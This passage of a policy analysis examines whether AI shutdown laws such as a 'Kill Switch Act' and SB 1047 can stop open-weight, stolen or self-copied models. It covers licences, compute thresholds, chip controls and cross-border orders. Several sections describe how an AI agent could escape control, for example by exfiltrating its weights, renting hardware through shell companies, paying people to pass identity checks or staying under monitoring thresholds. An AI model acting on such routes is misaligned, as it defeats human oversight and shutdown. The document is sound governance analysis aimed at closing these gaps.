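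K3.1 Pro is too new for its download figures to mean much. Alibaba's older Qwen models give a better idea of how far open weights spread. Fortune (2026) reports more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months and, by Alibaba's own count, over 300,000 derivatives. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, had put the number of Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face at over 100,000 in March. The two counts may use different methods, so the difference is not necessarily growth.

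Automated software often downloads the same file repeatedly, so download counts don't measure how many copies are running. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open models, relies mainly on Hugging Face's public data on downloads and derivatives, which doesn't record how many copies people later deleted. But if only one in 1,000 of the Qwen downloads led to a lasting copy, there would be three million lasting copies and no list of where they are.

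Moonshot could not recall its models by contract either. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, which covers K3.1 Pro's predecessor, lets anyone copy, modify, redistribute and sell the model, and has no term requiring users to stop on request. A future licence could include such a term, but it would work only if users complied. It would also revive the fear behind the open-source objection to SB 1047, that somebody might take a model away from people who had built on it.

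The K3 licence does give Moonshot one way to require companies to shut the model down. A company that sells access to language models and has revenue above $20 million in any 12 months, including its affiliates' revenue, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot could write a shutdown clause into these agreements. Such clauses could cover a good share of K3's use, because the model needs so much hardware that many users probably reach it through hosting companies instead of running it themselves. No law in the table requires Moonshot to include one.

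### Why the Kill Switch Act misses most open-weight releases

The bill applies only to companies that offer a system to others through a hosted service or "other similar mechanism" and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A laboratory that only publishes a model's weights does not meet the first condition, unless a download link counts as a similar mechanism. It also almost certainly earns less than $500 million a year from the model, because it gives the model away.

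Moonshot also sells access to its models, so it may pass the hosting test. But if the department treats K3.1 Pro as a separate technology from K3, the bill probably wouldn't cover it until at least January 2028, because the revenue test uses the previous year's revenue.

Hosting companies are a more promising target. A big cloud company that earned $600 million a year from running K3.1 Pro for customers would itself be covered and would have to be able to stop its copies. But if six smaller companies each earned $100 million a year from the same model, none would be covered, even though the same number of people might be using it.

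The U.S. House of Representatives text gives Homeland Security a way to narrow the gap. When the department updates the definitions of covered companies and technologies, it must consider "the manner in which the model weights" are available. The bill does not specify which way this factor should count, so the department could use it either to cover companies that publish weights or to exclude them.

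Widening the definition would not solve much by itself, because the duty is to be able to stop inference and cut off users' access, and Moonshot can't do either on someone else's computer. The rule would ban the release of powerful weights if applied strictly, and would cover only Moonshot's own servers, as it does now, if applied loosely. The department would do better to lower the revenue threshold for hosting companies and to require publishers to be able to withdraw the download page and warn known users. Withdrawing the page would slow the spread of a model that turned out to be dangerous, though anyone with a copy could upload it again.

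### Stolen and self-copied models

To run somewhere else, an agent has to get hold of its weights, move that very large file, rent or break into suitable hardware, and start the model there. Evaluations in 2025 found that leading models could do many of these steps separately, at least against weak security. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, models had more trouble passing cloud companies' identity checks and setting up long-lasting copies. The International AI Safety Report of early 2026 found early signs of the abilities that a loss of control would require, but not at a sufficient level.

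Those results are old by the field's standards. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Moving and running a model of several terabytes is still much harder, but it would be unwise to assume that it will stay difficult for agents for long. An intruder can also steal weights without any help from the model.

In such a case, the Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security issue an order, because it treats a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control. But the order could go only to the covered company. If the hypothetical developer's model had copied itself to the rented server, the developer would switch off the hosted copy, and hospitals and electricity companies would lose their service. The copy that had caused the emergency would keep running. Such an order might still be justified if the hosted copies were likely to escape too,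 or were helping the one that had, but otherwise it would only harm the developer's customers.

SB 1047 contained no power to order a shutdown, but some of its other duties were better suited to stolen or escaped models. Before training began, developers would have needed reasonable protection against theft, including by highly skilled and well-funded attackers. They would have had 72 hours to report a dangerous theft or escape. They would also have had to take reasonable care that people could trace a model's actions back to it.

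Tracing matters because nobody can order a shutdown without knowing whom to order. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise by the American research organisation RAND, participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Correct attribution emerged as a key need for shaping the international response. The Hugging Face breach was a mild version of this problem, since the company announced it before anyone had worked out whose agents were responsible.

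### Cutting off the computer instead of the model

If the developer can't stop a copy, the owner of the computer it runs on usually can. SB 1047 relied on owners in this way for computing clusters, which it defined as networked machines able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that threshold takes about 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, so the rule covered only the largest data centres.

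The operator would have had to be able to cut off a customer that used enough computing to train a covered model. It would also have had to record the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment, email address and telephone number, along with the IP addresses and times of each access, and to check the information each time the customer returned for that much computing.

These rules would not depend on who made the model or how the customer got it. The UK proposals for data centres share this major advantage.

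However, running a model takes far less computing than training one. A thief running a single compressed copy of a model the size of K3.1 Pro on 18 chips would need about 176 years to use the 10^26 operations that defined a covered model, so the data centre's operator would have had no duty to check that customer or to be able to cut them off. A thief running 1,000 copies on 18,000 chips would use that much in about nine weeks. SB 1047 would therefore have reached a stolen model only after it had spread widely within one data centre.

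Legislators could lower the threshold to cover anyone renting 18 chips, but operators would then have to collect payment details and access records for many universities and small companies. SB 1047 would have given customers some privacy. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that operators would have shown the Attorney General records of their compliance, but not the customer records themselves. Corporate customers could have given a company contact instead of a named individual. Even so, a low threshold would create a large register of who was doing AI research, which would interest both hackers and governments.

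One compromise would keep detailed customer checks for big users but require operators to be able to cut off any customer, however small. Most can probably do this already, since they need it for customers who don't pay. This would affect privacy very little, because operators would not have to collect any new information.

A thief could also get around customer checks by renting chips through a shell company with a plausible website, or by breaking into the account of a customer who had already passed them. Models struggled with identity checks in 2025, which suggests that the checks may still delay an AI agent acting alone, though it could pay a person to pass them.

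SB 1047's penalties were weak here too. An operator that broke the rules would have faced a fine of at most $50,000 for a first violation, while a customer large enough to trigger those rules might be spending $100 million. The rules would not have affected the computer in the depot, which the contractor owns, or a data centre in another country whose owner had no business in California.

### Controls built into chips

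Some proposals would build the control into the hardware. One version would require a chip to report its approximate location, so that regulators can detect smuggling. A stronger version would require the chip to receive a new digital licence every few weeks, and to slow down or stop if none arrives. This is similar to the expiring permits a developer might use on its own servers, except that the chip does the checking and someone other than the developer issues the permits.

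Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, extend the idea of stopping hardware to the whole world. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks AI development is on course for catastrophe. They favour building a global "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI, and then agreeing on an international halt. To do this, governments would need to know where the advanced chips are and what people use them for.

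Licensed chips could in principle stop all four kinds of copy, including the stolen one abroad. But a chip cannot easily detect whether the arithmetic it is doing belongs to a stolen model or a weather forecast. To stop the copy on the rented server, the authority would have to find out which chips it was using, which requires good intelligence, or withhold the licences of every chip it might be using, which could close a whole data centre.

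The licences would also greatly reduce openness. Whoever issued them could turn off a rival's research or a foreign country's hospitals, and an attacker who stole the signing keys could do the same. A government that already worries about American control over AI models is unlikely to buy chips that Washington can disable, and would have good reason to buy Chinese ones instead.

Manufacturers also can't add a secure lock to chips they have already sold. Suppose there are ten million suitable chips in the world and 99.9% have the lock. The remaining 10,000 could still run 555 compressed copies of a model the size of K3.1 Pro. Chip controls might therefore be good at preventing someone from training a new frontier model, which takes thousands of chips in one place for months, but they would be much less reliable for stopping every copy of an existing one.

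### When nobody can find the copies

None of these measures would reach a model that had spread to thousands of servers in many countries. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three options that one country might then carry out alone and quickly: an electromagnetic pulse from high above the Earth, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools. The paper is explicitly preliminary, and all three options look like very bad policy.

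An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion would damage electronics across a huge area. It might stop some of the copies, but it would also disrupt the power network, hospitals and efforts to coordinate the response. Other countries might mistake it for the start of a nuclear war, and would have some reason to if the explosion happened above their territory.

Shutting down the internet would cut a model off from most of the things it could harm, which may be enough for a while, but it would not stop the model if its server still had electricity. It would also prevent developers from sending stop commands to servers they do control, so the expiring permits would have to stop the models on those servers. Every country would have to take part, or the copies could keep communicating through the countries that did not.

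A specialised AI that found and disabled copies would, if it worked, do much less damage. Someone would have to build it beforehand, with a reliable stop button of its own, and it would have to break into innocent people's computers in countries that had not consented.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) addresses the less dramatic but more useful task of preparing for such an emergency. A government that already knows whom to call at each large cloud company, at home and abroad, may be able to act while there are five stolen copies rather than 5,000.

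### Where borders stop a shutdown order

A country can bind its own companies and foreign ones that want to do business there. The EU uses its power over foreign companies when it applies the AI Act to anyone who sells in Europe. Neither power is much use against a server whose owner does no business in the country that wants it switched off.

The Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security investigate outside the United States "consistent with applicable law", but would not give it the power to seize or switch off a computer there. The department would have to ask the other government, which might take weeks to reply. An informal call to the server's owner might work within an hour if the owner was honest and the evidence convincing.

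Open-weight models make this harder because many of the most popular ones come from China. Hugging Face (2026) found that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on its platform over the previous year. An American order to the Chinese developer Moonshot would be difficult to enforce if the company had few assets in the US, and a Chinese order would not bind a contractor in Norway. Even if both governments agreed to withdraw a model, each would still have to find the copies in its own country.

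### Is a duty with this gap worth having?

Supporters of a shutdown duty can reply that most people use hosted models. ChatGPT alone has hundreds of millions of users, who all depend on servers that OpenAI or its partners run. The strongest open models need hardware that few people own. A faulty update to a hosted model can affect thousands of control rooms at once, compared with one depot for a fault in the contractor's copy. OpenAI was able to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face because they were running on its own systems.

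Critics can answer that a duty covering only the developer's servers fails to serve the law's purpose. Legislators took up the subject because they feared an AI that resists its operators, and a system that can resist shutdown might also be able to escape those servers. Criminals have good reason to choose a copy that nobody can switch off. Withdrawing a hosted model also achieves less as open models catch up, because anyone who wants the dangerous ability can soon download a model that has it. On this view, a shutdown would cut off law-abiding users such as an electricity company without stopping an attacker who runs a model elsewhere.

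The critics are right about downloaded models, but they underrate the value of being able to stop the hosted copy early when a model is stolen or copies itself. Every such copy starts as a file on a computer that the developer or a partner controls, and moving that file takes time. A 1.4-terabyte file takes about three hours to move at one gigabit a second, the speed of a fast office connection, and less than 20 minutes at ten gigabits a second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to a tenth of a gigabit a second, it takes 31 hours.

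A developer that notices the transfer within an hour and can shut everything down in ten minutes could therefore prevent the escape the law is meant to address. Such a limit on outbound data would interfere little with a model that mostly sends text, because its answers are tiny compared with its weights. A shutdown law should require this limit, or something equally effective, along with the shutdown capability.

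The developer of an open-weight model has to judge its risk before publishing the weights. For these models, SB 1047's ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm would therefore have mattered far more than its shutdown clause.
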